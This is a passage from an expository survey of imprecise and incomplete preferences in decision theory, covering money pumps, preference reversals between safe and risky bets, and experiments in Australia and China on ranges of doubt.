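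Someone who tosses a coin at every offer will eventually make all four swaps if the trader keeps offering them. *Randomization vs. selection* shows that always picking at random between options one cannot compare can lead to such losses, and that deliberately selecting one option avoids them. A fixed weight also protects the person if they apply it to every trade on the same scale. Each bet then has one value, so a series of improvements cannot end in a worse bet.

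*Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) replies to the objection by separating two meanings of "preference": a person's judgements about what is good for them, and what they choose. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) restates the argument that the judgements can be incomplete and the choices intransitive without the person ever becoming worse off, as long as they keep the status quo until someone offers them something unambiguously better.

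In the example, such a person refuses the first swap and keeps the ¥24 bet. Their choices may still look inconsistent. If they hold the ¥24 bet, they keep it when offered the $-bet, and if they hold the $-bet, they keep it when offered a 70% chance of ¥25. If each refusal meant that they liked what they kept at least as much as what they were offered, they would have to like the ¥24 bet at least as much as the ¥25 bet, which they don't. But a trader cannot profit from this pattern, because the person only declines to trade. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) adds that this explanation leaves preferences unchanged. Behavioural economists usually let preferences change with what a person owns, which makes it impossible to say whether a trade made the person better off.

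Keeping the status quo can still mean missing a gain. Suppose a person holds the ¥24 bet, and a trader offers to swap it for the $-bet and will then offer to swap the $-bet for a 70% chance of ¥25. If the person refuses the first swap, they miss a sure improvement. *Why Not Subagents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a "Caprice Rule" that avoids this by requiring the person to look ahead. They may choose freely between unranked options, but must not follow a series of trades if another available series leads to something they surely prefer. Here they would make both swaps, and they would refuse trades that take them down to ¥4.

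The Caprice Rule works only if people know which offers are coming, but the objection assumes that they do. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money-pump argument is meant to show that otherwise rational people would pay to keep what was already theirs, even though they foresaw each choice. People with unranked options can avoid this by planning, so the objection counts against deciding each trade in isolation, not against incomplete preferences.

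When offers come as a surprise, inertia prevents a person from trading down, but Bewley does not claim that rationality requires inertia. He gives an example in which failing to plan leaves someone worse off. They borrow against a future income of either 3 or 5, and think the chance of the lower income is between one in six and one in three. They borrow 2, ignoring the possibility that insurance will become available. When an insurer does make an offer, they turn it down, because it would leave them worse off if the chance of the lower income were one in six. Yet if they had borrowed slightly more from the start and planned to buy some insurance, they would have done better at every probability in their range, however unlikely the offer had seemed.

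## How could imprecision cause preference reversals?

Someone who cannot rank two bets can still choose between them by tossing a coin or keeping the one they have. Valuing a bet is harder because they have to pick a point on a scale, and the range of points they could pick is wider for some bets than for others. In 1986 K. MacCrimmon and M. Smith used this difference to explain preference reversals in an unpublished paper, *Imprecise equivalences*. The same reasoning implies that the opposite pattern should appear if people value bets in chances of winning instead of money. Butler and Loomes tested this in their 2007 study and found both patterns, the second apparently for the first time.

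### Ruling out the obviously wrong answers

The 2007 study used the two bets from the last section, but in Australian dollars. The P-bet offers a 70% chance of A$24, and the $-bet offers a 25% chance of A$80. Suppose a person has to state a certainty equivalent for each bet but has no exact figure in mind. Each bet must be worth more than nothing and less than its prize, so the permissible values run from A$0 to A$80 for the $-bet but only from A$0 to A$24 for the P-bet. The person's imprecision range for each bet is the part of this span in which they are unsure.

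Both spans start at zero, so all the extra room for the $-bet is at the top. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) explain in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that an unsure person can easily value the $-bet above the P-bet without being obviously wrong. A$30 is a reasonable answer for the $-bet but absurd for the P-bet. When the same person chooses directly between the bets, they don't use a scale, so the extra room doesn't help the $-bet. Some people will therefore choose the P-bet but put a higher value on the $-bet, which is the standard reversal.

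Now suppose the person has to state a probability equivalent for each bet, as a chance of winning A$160. A 70% chance of A$160 is better than a 70% chance of A$24, so the answer for the P-bet must be below 70%. For the same reason, the answer for the $-bet must be below 25%. The P-bet now has the wider range of possible answers, so people should tend to value it more highly, and those who choose the $-bet will often make the opposite reversal.

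| Permissible values | In money | As a chance of A$160 |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet | A$0 to A$24 | 0% to 70% |
| $-bet | A$0 to A$80 | 0% to 25% |

In the extreme case where people picked their answers at random from the permissible ranges, they would give the $-bet the higher money value 85% of the time and the P-bet the higher probability value 82% of the time. If they also chose between the bets by tossing a coin, they would make the standard reversal 42.5% of the time and the opposite one 7.5% of the time with money values. With probability values, the figures would be about 9% and 41%. Real people do not answer like this. Random money values for the $-bet would average A$40, twice its expected value.

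The example also illustrates a rule that holds for any data on reversals. As before, let a be the share of cases in which both answers favour the P-bet, b the share of standard reversals and c the share of opposite reversals. People choose the P-bet in a + b of all cases and value it more highly in a + c, so

(share choosing the P-bet) − (share valuing it more highly) = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

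Standard reversals are therefore more common than opposite ones only if more people choose the P-bet than value it above the other bet. A theory of both patterns has to explain why people favor the P-bet less often in money valuations than in choices, but more often in probability valuations.

### The two patterns in one experiment

To find participants' values, Butler and Loomes gave 89 students and staff at the University of Western Australia a series of choices between a bet and an alternative that changed in small steps. In the money task the alternative was a sure sum, and in the probability task it was a chance of winning A$160. For some participants the alternative started out obviously better than the bet and got steadily worse, and for others it started out worse and improved.

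At each step, participants answered on the four-answer confidence scale, where the two middle answers meant they "probably" preferred one option or the other. The point where they switched options gave their value for the bet, and the steps where they answered "probably" gave their imprecision range. This is a broad measure of doubt, because it includes steps where people leaned towards one option but were not certain.

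These answers did not affect participants' pay, since Butler and Loomes knew of no simple way to reward people for telling "definitely" and "probably" apart. In a second stage, participants made 43 choices, including direct choices between the two bets, and were paid according to one of them picked at random. They earned A$26 on average.

The full results appear in Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, who later repeated the experiment in China:

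| | Valued in money | Valued as a chance of A$160 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet and valued it more highly | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| Standard reversal | 57.3% | 4.5% |
| Opposite reversal | 1.1% | 20.2% |
| Chose the $-bet and valued it at least as highly | 30.3% | 11.2% |

With money values, 51 people made the standard reversal and one made the opposite. With probability values, four made the standard reversal and 18 made the opposite. The standard reversals include any ties in value. On average, participants valued the P-bet at A$14 and the $-bet at A$21.80, but when they gave values as chances of winning A$160, the averages were 32.4% for the P-bet and 15.5% for the $-bet.

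The choices in the two columns are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the valuations. Only 11 of the 89 participants valued the P-bet more highly in money, but 75 did so in chances of winning. At least 64 people therefore ranked the P-bet first in chances of winning but not in money. This failure of procedure invariance is larger than the gap between choosing and pricing, and it does not depend on the choices.

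Reversals were also less common overall with probability values, at 24.7% compared with 58.4%. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) found the same difference with a different method, in which participants stated their values and had a financial incentive to be honest.

### Did the width of the doubt change with the scale?

If the explanation is right, people should be less sure about the $-bet when they value the bets in money, and less sure about the P-bet when they value them in chances of winning. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, confirm that the 2007 ranges were wider for the $-bet in money and wider for the P-bet when expressed as a chance of winning A$160.

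The paid choices support the same conclusion. In the second stage, participants chose between each bet and each of five sure sums. As the sums rose, the share of people choosing the $-bet fell more slowly than the share choosing the P-bet, as we would expect if people hesitate over a wider range of sums for the $-bet. When the alternatives were increasing chances of A$160, the share choosing the P-bet fell more slowly.

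Butler and colleagues then ran a larger test with 138 students at the University of East Anglia. The $-bet was a 25% chance of £40, and the P-bet was a 90% or 65% chance of £10. Each student compared both bets with four sure sums, from £4 to £10, and with four chances, from 10% to 25%, of winning £60. They made every choice at least three times, and one choice counted for payment. Answers varied more for the $-bet when the alternative was a sure sum, and more for the P-bets when the alternative was a chance of £60.

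These results count against a simple version of the measurement-error view, in which each bet has an exact value and its own fixed amount of random noise. On this view, a bet that is noisier than another when people compare it with cash should also be noisier when they compare it with a lottery. A set of utilities avoids this problem. In the set from the last section, one bet had the wider range on one scale, and the other bet had the wider range on the other scale. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) shows that the same pattern should arise more generally when a person's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment and the riskier bet has the higher expected value.

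### Why a wider range is not enough

The argument from permissible spans makes it tempting to conclude that the bet with the wider range will usually get the higher value. The ranges in the last section show that this is wrong. They ran from ¥11.76 to ¥16.80 for the P-bet and from ¥5 to ¥20 for the $-bet. Suppose a person states a value for each bet by picking a point at random from its range, with every point equally likely. The average pick for the P-bet is ¥14.28, so the chance that the $-bet gets the higher value is

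(20 − 14.28) / (20 − 5) ≈ 38%

The $-bet has a range three times as wide, but it usually gets the lower value because its midpoint is only ¥12.50. If every point in a range is equally likely, the bet with the higher midpoint will get the higher value more than half the time, however wide the ranges are, although a wider range brings the odds closer to even.

On the probability scale, the P-bet's range was 16.8% to 34.3% and the $-bet's was 20.0% to 22.4%. The same calculation gives the P-bet the higher value about 75% of the time. This is the right result, but it occurs because the P-bet's midpoint is higher, at 25.6% compared with 21.2%.

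How many reversals this would produce depends on how people choose. If they toss a coin, money values lead to the standard reversal 19% of the time and the opposite reversal 31% of the time, whereas experiments find that the standard reversal is more common. If they instead choose according to whatever attitude to risk comes to mind, they choose the P-bet 71% of the time. Standard reversals are then more common than opposite ones, at 27% compared with 18%, but the gap is only 9 percentage points, compared with 56 in the 2007 experiment.

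Loomes and colleagues show that this problem is not specific to the example. If the same mix of attitudes to risk determines both choices and valuations, a person who usually chooses the P-bet should also have a higher median value for it than for the $-bet, whether they state it in money or in chances of winning. Someone with an exponent of 0.75, halfway through the set, values the P-bet at ¥14.92 and the $-bet at ¥12.60, or at 24.0% and 21.1% in chances of winning ¥100. Random variation around these values would produce some reversals, but it cannot explain why most participants in Australia gave the $-bet a higher money value while most of them chose the P-bet.

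Something else must raise the money values people give the $-bet. Either the whole range of these values lies higher than a person's choices would suggest, or people pick answers near the top of the range, closer to the prize.

### Where the measured ranges were

MacCrimmon and Smith's explanation relies on the first possibility, because the extra room for the $-bet is all at the top of the scale. Butler and Loomes adopt the same model. In their later paper on violations of expected utility theory, they let a person pick any point in the range, and they treat the midpoint as a typical answer rather than assuming that people aim for the top.

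That paper also describes where the ranges from the 2007 experiment were. For the $-bet, the range typically started between 15% and 20% of the way up the scale of sure sums and ended just over 40% of the way up. For the P-bet, it started between a third and a half of the way up and ended between 60% and 80% of the way up. If the scales ran from zero to the prize, the middle of these figures gives the following ranges:

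| | Range | Midpoint | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | A$10 to A$16.80 | A$13.40 | A$14.00 |
| $-bet | A$14 to A$32 | A$23.00 | A$21.80 |

The $-bet's range is much higher than the ¥5 to ¥20 in the example. If people picked points at random from these two ranges, they would value the $-bet more highly about 97% of the time. In the experiment, 88% valued it at least as highly as the P-bet. The comparison is rough because the ranges are typical figures for the whole group, but they are clearly high enough to produce the standard pattern.

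The average values are close to the midpoints, and the average for the $-bet is slightly below its midpoint, so there is no sign that people tended towards the top of the range when they settled on a value.

High ranges can also explain what the economist Peter Fishburn called strong reversals, in which a person chooses the P-bet but values the $-bet at more than the P-bet's prize. For example, someone might value the $-bet at A$30 but choose a P-bet that pays at most A$24. Butler and Loomes found such reversals in 2007 and doubt that even the latest version of prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, can plausibly account for them. If the person's range for the $-bet goes up to A$32, they can be unsure whether they prefer the $-bet to A$30 and also unsure which bet they prefer. The containment claim allows a strong reversal in that case, but not when the person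 is sure they prefer the P-bet.

### What puts the range so high?

A person's attitude to risk does not seem to explain why the $-bet's range is so high. With the power utilities from the last section, the P-bet's range of A$10 to A$16.80 corresponds to exponents between about 0.4 and 1, while the $-bet's range of A$14 to A$32 corresponds to exponents between about 0.8 and 1.5. An exponent above 1 means a person likes risk, and anyone with such an exponent would choose the $-bet over the P-bet. Yet 68.5% of participants chose the P-bet. No single set of exponents fits both ranges, so the valuation task itself probably pushed the $-bet's range up.

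Butler and Loomes think that unsure people look for reference points, which could cause preference reversals if they also influence where the doubt begins and ends. They cite two earlier studies. In one, by Ian Bateman and colleagues, people ranked the same two lotteries and sure sums alongside different sets of other lotteries. The rankings implied values for the two lotteries that were about 50% higher when most of the other lotteries were worse than when most were better. In the other study, Pavlo Blavatskyy and Wolfgang Köhler found that restricting the range that values could come from strongly affected how people valued lotteries.

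The 2007 sessions provide some evidence too. In other questions, participants compared bets with alternatives that ran from obviously worse to obviously better, measured in percentage points of probability. These extremes were 100 points apart for four of the bets and 40 points apart for a fifth. In the group with a top prize of A$40, the imprecision range was 21 to 23 points wide for the first four bets and 9 points wide for the fifth. In every case, that was between a fifth and a quarter of the distance between the extremes.

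This could be an artefact of the procedure. The alternatives changed by two points at a time for the first four bets and by one point for the fifth, so participants went through 50 or 40 steps. Someone who became unsure after a certain number of steps, whatever the bet, would produce nearly the same result. However, participants were not simply counting steps, because their doubts about the $-bet ended less than halfway up the scale, while those about the P-bet continued well past the middle.

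Alternatively, people may start from the prize and adjust downwards by too little, which is how Lichtenstein and Slovic explained overpricing. If people do this before deciding which sums they are sure about, it would raise the whole range as well as the final value. We therefore cannot tell from the position of the range whether the permissible span or the prize influenced people, especially since the prize of each bet is also the top of its span.

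In both cases, seeing a scale of sums should matter. Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments support this. When they inferred the value of each bet from people's repeated choices between the bet and various sure sums, the usual pattern of reversals largely disappeared. The pattern was very strong when the same people stated a value directly, with a financial incentive to be honest. Butler and Loomes also used choices between bets and sums in 2007, but the sums went steadily up or down the scale, which may have made the scale's limits more obvious.

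This is a difficulty for the imprecision view. If the valuation task moves the whole range, the range depends partly on the procedure, and a value inside it is weak evidence for the containment claim. A stricter test would measure the range with one procedure and check whether answers to another fall inside it.

### What other theories predict for the probability task

Tversky and colleagues favoured a different explanation, scale compatibility, which holds that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as their answer. In a money valuation they pay more attention to the prize, which favours the $-bet. In a probability valuation they should pay more attention to the chance of winning, which favours the P-bet. Scale compatibility therefore predicts the same two patterns as imprecision, but it does not require any doubt. Even a person who is sure which bet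 they prefer could give too much weight to the prize when stating a price.

Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, makes a different prediction. It assumes that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option, and that large regrets count disproportionately more than small ones. Preferences can then go round in a circle. For example, a person may prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to a sure A$15, and the sure A$15 to the P-bet. They will choose the P-bet over the $-bet but value the P-bet below A$15 and the $-bet above A$15, without any doubt or bias in their answers.

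In this circle, the safest option beats the middle one, the middle one beats the riskiest and the riskiest beats the safest. In the money task, the safest option is the sure sum. In the probability task, the P-bet is the safest, the $-bet is in the middle and the chance of winning A$160 is the riskiest, so the person prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to the chance of A$160 and the chance of A$160 to the P-bet. They choose the P-bet but give the $-bet the higher probability equivalent, which is again the standard reversal. Regret theory therefore predicts mostly standard reversals on both scales, but in the 2007 study opposite reversals were more than four times as common as standard ones on the probability scale.

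Other evidence suggests that regret is not the main cause. Loomes and Pogrebna found that most people's choices were transitive once random variation was taken into account. In *Testing explanations of preference reversal*, Cubitt, Munro and Starmer (2004) found a pattern of reversals that conflicted with all of economists' best-known explanations. Regret may still play a part, since Loomes and colleagues found some intransitive preferences in 2010 that they could not attribute to error.

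A theory can also predict both patterns without assuming a range of doubt. Blavatskyy's *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* combines expected utility theory with an element of chance in people's choices. The model predicts more standard reversals with money values, more opposite reversals with probability values, and some strong reversals. Collins and James found that it could explain how often reversals occurred with probability values. The two patterns are therefore not enough to show that people are unsure of their preferences. The imprecision view also requires that people's reversals occur where they report doubt, and the group averages from 2007 cannot show whether this happened.

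## Do measured ranges account for the reversals people show?

Shi and colleagues tested the containment claim directly by checking whether people's values for a bet fell inside their own ranges. They recruited 175 students at a university in Dalian, China, and used the 2007 bets with payoffs in yuan (a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80).

### Paying a fee to choose

In one part of the experiment, students chose between the two bets nine times, with other questions in between. They also valued each bet through a series of choices between the bet and a sure sum. The first sum for the P-bet was ¥12, and each later sum halved the range in which the student's value could still lie.

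In another part, for each sum, students could pay ¥0.10 to choose the bet, pay ¥0.10 to choose the sum, or let a computer pick one of the two at random for free. The sums at which a student let the computer pick make up their randomisation range. Unsure students could also have picked at random themselves, but they would have paid ¥0.10 for the same result.

A student with an exact value would let the computer pick at most once per task. Suppose they value the P-bet at ¥15 and the sum is ¥16. The computer's free random pick is worth about ¥15.50 to them, so they do better to pay ¥0.10 and take the ¥16. The free pick is better only for sums between ¥14.80 and ¥15.20, and the sums were more than ¥1 apart, so at most one could fall in that range. In the experiment, 77.7% of students let the computer pick at least once, and 64.6% did so at least twice in the same task.

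The average range in money was ¥1.35 for the P-bet and ¥4.74 for the $-bet. These averages include zeros for the 73% of students who had no range for the P-bet and the 52% who had none for the $-bet. When the alternative was a chance of winning ¥100, the P-bet had the wider range, at 6 percentage points compared with 4 for the $-bet. Reversals also followed the 2007 pattern. With money values, 42.9% of students made the standard reversal and 4.6% the opposite one. With probability values, the figures were 9.1% and 20.0%.

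### Values outside a person's own range

Someone who pays to take ¥20 instead of the $-bet should also take the ¥20 when choosing is free. A student's value for a bet should therefore lie inside their randomisation range. For 49 students (28%), at least one money value fell outside it. Another 79 students had no money range for either bet and so could not fail this test. Among the remaining 96, the failure rate was 51%.

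| | Students with a range | Value inside it | Value above it | Value below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 47 | 37 | 6 | 4 |
| $-bet | 84 | 40 | 36 | 8 |

The ranges contained most values for the P-bet but fewer than half of those for the $-bet. Most of the values outside the ranges came from students who valued the $-bet above the top of their own range, which is the direction that produces standard reversals.

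The containment claim also implies that people should switch between the bets only if their ranges overlap, because otherwise they should be sure which bet they prefer. Of the 56 students whose money ranges overlapped, 28 switched at least once in the nine choices between the bets. Of the other 119, 60 switched, nearly the same share. Treating a single odd choice as a mistake lowers the shares to 29% and 34%, but students with overlapping ranges were still no more likely to switch.

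Overlap was not much better at predicting reversals. Half of the students with overlapping ranges made the standard reversal, compared with 39.5% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 75 standard reversals, 47 came from students whose ranges did not overlap.

### Was the fee too small?

A defender of the containment claim could reply that the randomisation range is narrower than the true range. A student who leans slightly towards the bet may pay the ¥0.10 fee, which is less than two US cents, and still be unsure. Some people also like to make their own decisions. Students who cared more about control had narrower ranges, so some may have paid the fee without a clear preference.

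The students' own reports support this reply. Shi and colleagues also asked students how sure they were of each choice. The range of sums over which they were less than fully sure averaged ¥1.84 for the P-bet and ¥6.23 for the $-bet, both about a third wider than the randomisation ranges. In the 2007 study, where people could say they "probably" preferred an option, typical ranges for the same bets were much wider, at about A$7 and A$18.

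The reply works well against the evidence on overlap. Two thirds of the students without overlapping ranges had no money range at all, and many of them could have switched anyway because they had mild doubts that the fee kept them from reporting. The reply works less well against the evidence on values outside the range. If the fee cut a similar amount off both ends of the range, values should fall above and below it about equally often, but for the $-bet 36 were above and only eight were below.

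Carelessness could also explain this imbalance, but not the low values given for the P-bet on the probability scale. Most of the ¥0 to ¥80 scale lies above a typical value for the $-bet, so random answers would usually be too high. They would usually be too high for the P-bet as well, because the probability scale ran from 0% to 70% and the average answer was 26.5%. But only six of those values were above the student's range, while 20 were below it. The idea that a wide scale pulls answers upwards does not explain these low values either.

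### Simulating the experiment

Even if the ranges are too narrow, they might still predict how many reversals a group makes. To test this, Shi and colleagues used each student's answers to work out how likely that student was to make each kind of reversal, then simulated the whole experiment a million times.

In three versions, a single random process determined both choices and values. One version based this process on the nine repeated choices. Another took values from random points in the ranges and assumed that students were equally likely to choose either bet if the bets' ranges overlapped. The third used random points in the ranges for both tasks. In two other versions, values came from the ranges, but choices came from what students had actually chosen.

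| | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 42.9% | 4.6% | 9.3 |
| One process, from repeated choices | 12.7% | 12.4% | 1.0 |
| One process, coin toss if ranges overlap | 10.0% | 6.0% | 1.7 |
| One process, random points in the ranges | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| Two processes, coin toss for anyone who switched | 33.8% | 9.3% | 3.6 |
| Two processes, each student's own choice frequencies | 32.4% | 7.6% | 4.3 |

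A single process produces very little asymmetry and at most 25% reversals in total, compared with 47.5% in the experiment. Assuming that students randomise to hedge against doubts about their own tastes still gives totals of only 12.5% to 25.7%. Two separate processes come much closer, although the asymmetry ratio is still less than half of that in the experiment.

By the rule from the last section, the asymmetry is 38 percentage points: 56.6% of students chose the P-bet (going by their first choice), but only 18.3% valued it more highly. If students had picked random values from their ranges, about 31% would have valued the P-bet more highly, and the gap would have been 25 points. The ranges therefore account for about two thirds of the asymmetry. The rest arises because students' actual values favoured the $-bet more often than random picks would have.

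This two-thirds share does not support the containment claim, because if the ranges also determined choices, only about 31% of students would have chosen the P-bet. The ranges already favoured the $-bet more than choices did, probably because they were measured by having students compare each bet with sums of money. The procedure seems to influence the range as well as the answers.

For bets, the strict containment claim is therefore probably false. People do have ranges of doubt, and a range is a fair guide to how someone will value a P-bet. But people often give a $-bet a money value above the range they revealed in a very similar task, and comparing bets with money can shift the range away from what their choices imply. A wider measure of doubt would contain more of the values, but it would not remove the conflict between ranges and choices.

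### Values inferred from scattered choices

The students in China valued each bet through choices and still showed many reversals. But they made these choices one after another, so they could have noticed that the sums were closing in on a value. Loomes and Pogrebna made this harder to notice by scattering the choices among many others.

In their first experiment, 101 people compared a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40 with nine sure sums, from £4 to £12. They saw every pair four times, and chose between the two bets eight times. A bet's value was the sum at which a person would choose the bet half the time. Someone who chose the bet in B of the 36 comparisons had a value of

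£3.50 + £0.25 × B

so 16 choices of the bet gave a value of £7.50. Most people's choices varied, as they would if each bet had a range of doubt. But as the last section described, reversals mostly disappeared with these values and returned when the same people stated values directly. Stated values were too high for both kinds of bet, while Tversky and colleagues had found that people overpriced $-bets and slightly underpriced P-bets.

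These results suggest that the middle of a person's range is fairly consistent with their choices between bets, as long as nothing prompts them to think in terms of naming a price. This supports the idea that preferences have a stable core, but the results also show that stating a value can add a bias that is absent from the choices.

Loomes and Pogrebna also show how different widths alone can make people look inconsistent. Suppose someone values both bets at the same sum, but their choices vary over a wider range for the $-bet. When offered a higher sum, they choose the $-bet over it 27% of the time and the P-bet over it only 7% of the time. If they choose between the bets at random, the chance that they prefer the $-bet to the sum, the sum to the P-bet and the P-bet to the $-bet is

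0.27 × 0.93 × 0.50 ≈ 12.6%

The chance of the opposite circle is 0.50 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 2.6%. An experimenter who used only this sum would find one circle five times as often as the other, and might conclude that the person's preferences really were circular.

Collins and James had tested nine new pairs of lotteries as well as Lichtenstein and Slovic's original design, and found that chance could explain reversals with probability values. The Chinese data partly support this. With probability values, the two-process simulations matched the observed shares of both kinds of reversal to within sampling error, but none of the single-process simulations did.

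### Can the same model explain other anomalies?

If imprecision explained many anomalies, that would be a reason to keep the model despite its problems with reversals. Butler and Loomes extended the model to violations of betweenness and of independence. Independence, which the common ratio effect violates, is the principle that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of something else.

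The 89 participants in the 2007 sessions also looked for lotteries as good as particular bets. For 45 of them, the top prize was A$40. One bet was an 80% chance of A$40, and the alternatives ranged from a clearly better lottery (an 80% chance of A$40 and otherwise A$20) to a clearly worse one (an 80% chance of A$20 and otherwise nothing).

The alternative with the same average payoff as the bet is only a fifth of the way down this scale. An unsure person who picks a point near the middle will therefore accept a lower average payoff and seem cautious. When the bet is a 20% chance of A$40, the alternative with the same average payoff is four fifths of the way down. The same person, again picking near the middle, will now seem to like risk.

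The answers followed this pattern. For each percentage-point increase in the risk of winning nothing, participants required a 3.25-point increase in the chance of winning A$40 when the bet had an 80% chance, but only a 0.68-point increase when it had a 20% chance. Under expected utility theory, the two figures should be the same. For the 44 people whose top prize was A$60, the required increase fell from 2.89 to 0.56 points. In separate paid choices, 45 of the 89 participants strictly fitted the pattern and only two strictly fitted the opposite one.

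The paid choices also violated betweenness, which requires that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefer it to a mixture of the two. Only 21 of the 44 people chose a 60% chance of A$60 over a 90% chance of A$20, but 32 chose a mixture of these two lotteries over the 90% chance of A$20. The model can explain this too, because three quarters of the scale for valuing the mixture consists of alternatives that are better than the A$20 lottery.

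However, the paid choices offered only two lotteries at a time, with no scale whose limits could influence anyone. Either people imagine such limits for themselves or something else causes the pattern. Butler and Loomes accept that theories in which people distort probabilities can also explain these violations, but argue that such theories cannot explain the two opposite patterns of reversal. The Nottingham experiment is a bigger problem for the model, because participants with wider ranges were rarely more likely to violate expected utility theory.

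### Exact values with errors

Perhaps people have exact values after all, and make errors of different sizes when they choose and when they state a value. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out what this would imply. In the simplest case, a person whose exact value for a bet is v chooses a sure sum y over the bet if

y ≥ v + e₁

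and states a value of v + e₂ when asked. The errors e₁ and e₂ are symmetric around zero, but one may be larger than the other.

If y is above v, the person will favour the sum at least half the time in both tasks. But the two shares can differ a lot. If errors are large in choices and small in valuations, someone might choose the sum 60% of the time and value the bet below it 90% of the time. The usual test for reversals is whether the share of people who choose the safer option equals the share who value it more highly. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, people with exact values would pass this test only in special cases, such as when the errors are identical in both tasks.

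They replaced it with three looser tests and applied them to 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues. The usual test rejects equal shares in 56% of the experiments in each group. The new tests reject far fewer:

| Assumptions about people with exact values | What the two shares must satisfy | Rejected, earlier research | Rejected, recent studies |
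|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are symmetric | They differ by at most 50 percentage points | 3% | 0% |
| Errors are also unrelated to preferences | A somewhat tighter limit | 9% | 0.5% |
| Preferences are also spread symmetrically | Both are above 50% or both are below | 20% | 12% |

These tests are so loose that passing them is weak evidence for exact values. In the 2007 experiment, 68.5% of people chose the P-bet and 12.4% gave it the higher money value. That gap of 56 points exceeds the 50 that the loosest test allows, but with only 89 participants the excess isn't statistically significant. The Chinese results, at 56.6% and 18.3%, pass the two looser tests and narrowly fail the strictest one.

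The recent studies allow a more demanding test because they recorded choices and valuations from the same people. When the sum on offer was below the group's average value for a bet, 55% of the people who valued the bet at almost exactly that sum chose the safer option. They should have chosen the bet more than half the time, because some of them had probably stated too low a value by mistake, so their exact values should tend to be above the sum.

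When O'Donoghue and colleagues also assumed that preferences and errors follow a normal distribution, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were the same in choices and valuations for about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure sum with a bet that had two outcomes, and less cautious when the bet had three.

Given its assumptions about error, the analysis can show which differences random error could produce, but not whether a person has an exact value or a range. A person who picks random points from a range centred on ¥15 behaves just like someone with an exact value of ¥15 and symmetric errors. A failed test could mean that people have different preferences in the two tasks, or that their errors are lopsided, as they would be if sellers leaned towards the top of their range. The valuations were lopsided,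 with a median $2.77 above the mean. The data also did not include people's own reports of doubt, so they cannot show whether answers stayed inside a range.

The loosest test is more informative when it compares two ways of valuing the same bets. If people have exact values and symmetric errors, the results of any two procedures should differ by no more than 50 points. In the 2007 Australian experiment, the share of people who valued the P-bet more highly was 72 points larger when they stated values as chances of winning than when they stated them in money, a gap far too big to be a sampling accident. In China the gap was 49 points, just inside the limit. Symmetric errors around an exact value cannot explain the Australian results, and neither can random picks from a range whose centre stays the same on both scales.

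## How does imprecision differ from indifference?

A person who is indifferent between two options regards them as exactly equal in value, while a person with imprecise preferences cannot tell which is better. Both may hesitate over the choice and choose differently the next time. An experimenter can tell the two people apart by making one option slightly better.

Suppose someone cannot choose between options A and B. If they are indifferent, meaning they regard the two as equal, and they prefer A plus ¥1 to A, they must also prefer A plus ¥1 to B. If they still cannot choose between A plus ¥1 and B, they were not indifferent. Economists and philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and philosophers also use it to argue about whether some values are incomparable.

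Take the P-bet with a 70% chance of ¥24 and the $-bet with a 25% chance of ¥80. Someone with a single power utility and an exponent of about 0.855 values both bets at ¥15.80, so ¥1 in cash on top of either bet makes it the better one. Someone with the set of utilities from the earlier example, which runs from u(x) = x to u(x) = √x, reacts differently:

| Value as a sure sum | u(x) = x | u(x) = √x |
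|---|---|---|
| P-bet | ¥16.80 | ¥11.76 |
| P-bet plus ¥1 | ¥17.80 | ¥14.44 |
| $-bet | ¥20.00 | ¥5.00 |
| $-bet plus ¥1 | ¥21.00 | ¥9.00 |

Adding ¥1 to either bet still leaves the $-bet better under one utility and the P-bet better under the other. To make this person sure which bet is better, the experimenter would have to add more than ¥3.20 to the P-bet or more than about ¥2.40 to the $-bet.

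The test relies on transitivity, because it combines a preference for A plus ¥1 over A with indifference between A and B. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which rationality conditions must hold for such arguments to reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice.

### Comparing choices from several menus

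A single choice cannot reveal doubt. Someone who takes the $-bet may prefer it, may be indifferent, or may have picked it without knowing which bet they prefer. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choices from several menus can separate the last two cases. Their method uses all the options that a person would be willing to choose from each menu. For the person with the set of utilities, these are:

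| Menu | Options they would choose |
|---|---|
| P-bet, $-bet | Either |
| P-bet plus ¥1, $-bet | Either |
| P-bet, P-bet plus ¥1 | Only the P-bet plus ¥1 |
| All three | The P-bet plus ¥1 or the $-bet |

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain how to read such a table. If a person is indifferent between two options, anything they prefer to one they should also prefer to the other, and anything worse than one should be worse than the other. Here the person prefers the P-bet plus ¥1 to the P-bet but not to the $-bet, so they are undecided between the two original bets, not indifferent.

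The choices in the table break the weak axiom of revealed preference, economists' usual standard of consistency. Write C(S) for the options a person would choose from a menu S. The axiom requires that

x is in C(S) if the person has chosen x when **some** option in C(S) was available.

This person would choose the P-bet when the $-bet is available, and would choose the $-bet from the menu of three. The axiom therefore requires them to accept the P-bet from that menu too. They don't, because the menu also contains the P-bet with an extra ¥1.

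Eliaz and Ok replace this with a weaker condition, the weak axiom of revealed noninferiority:

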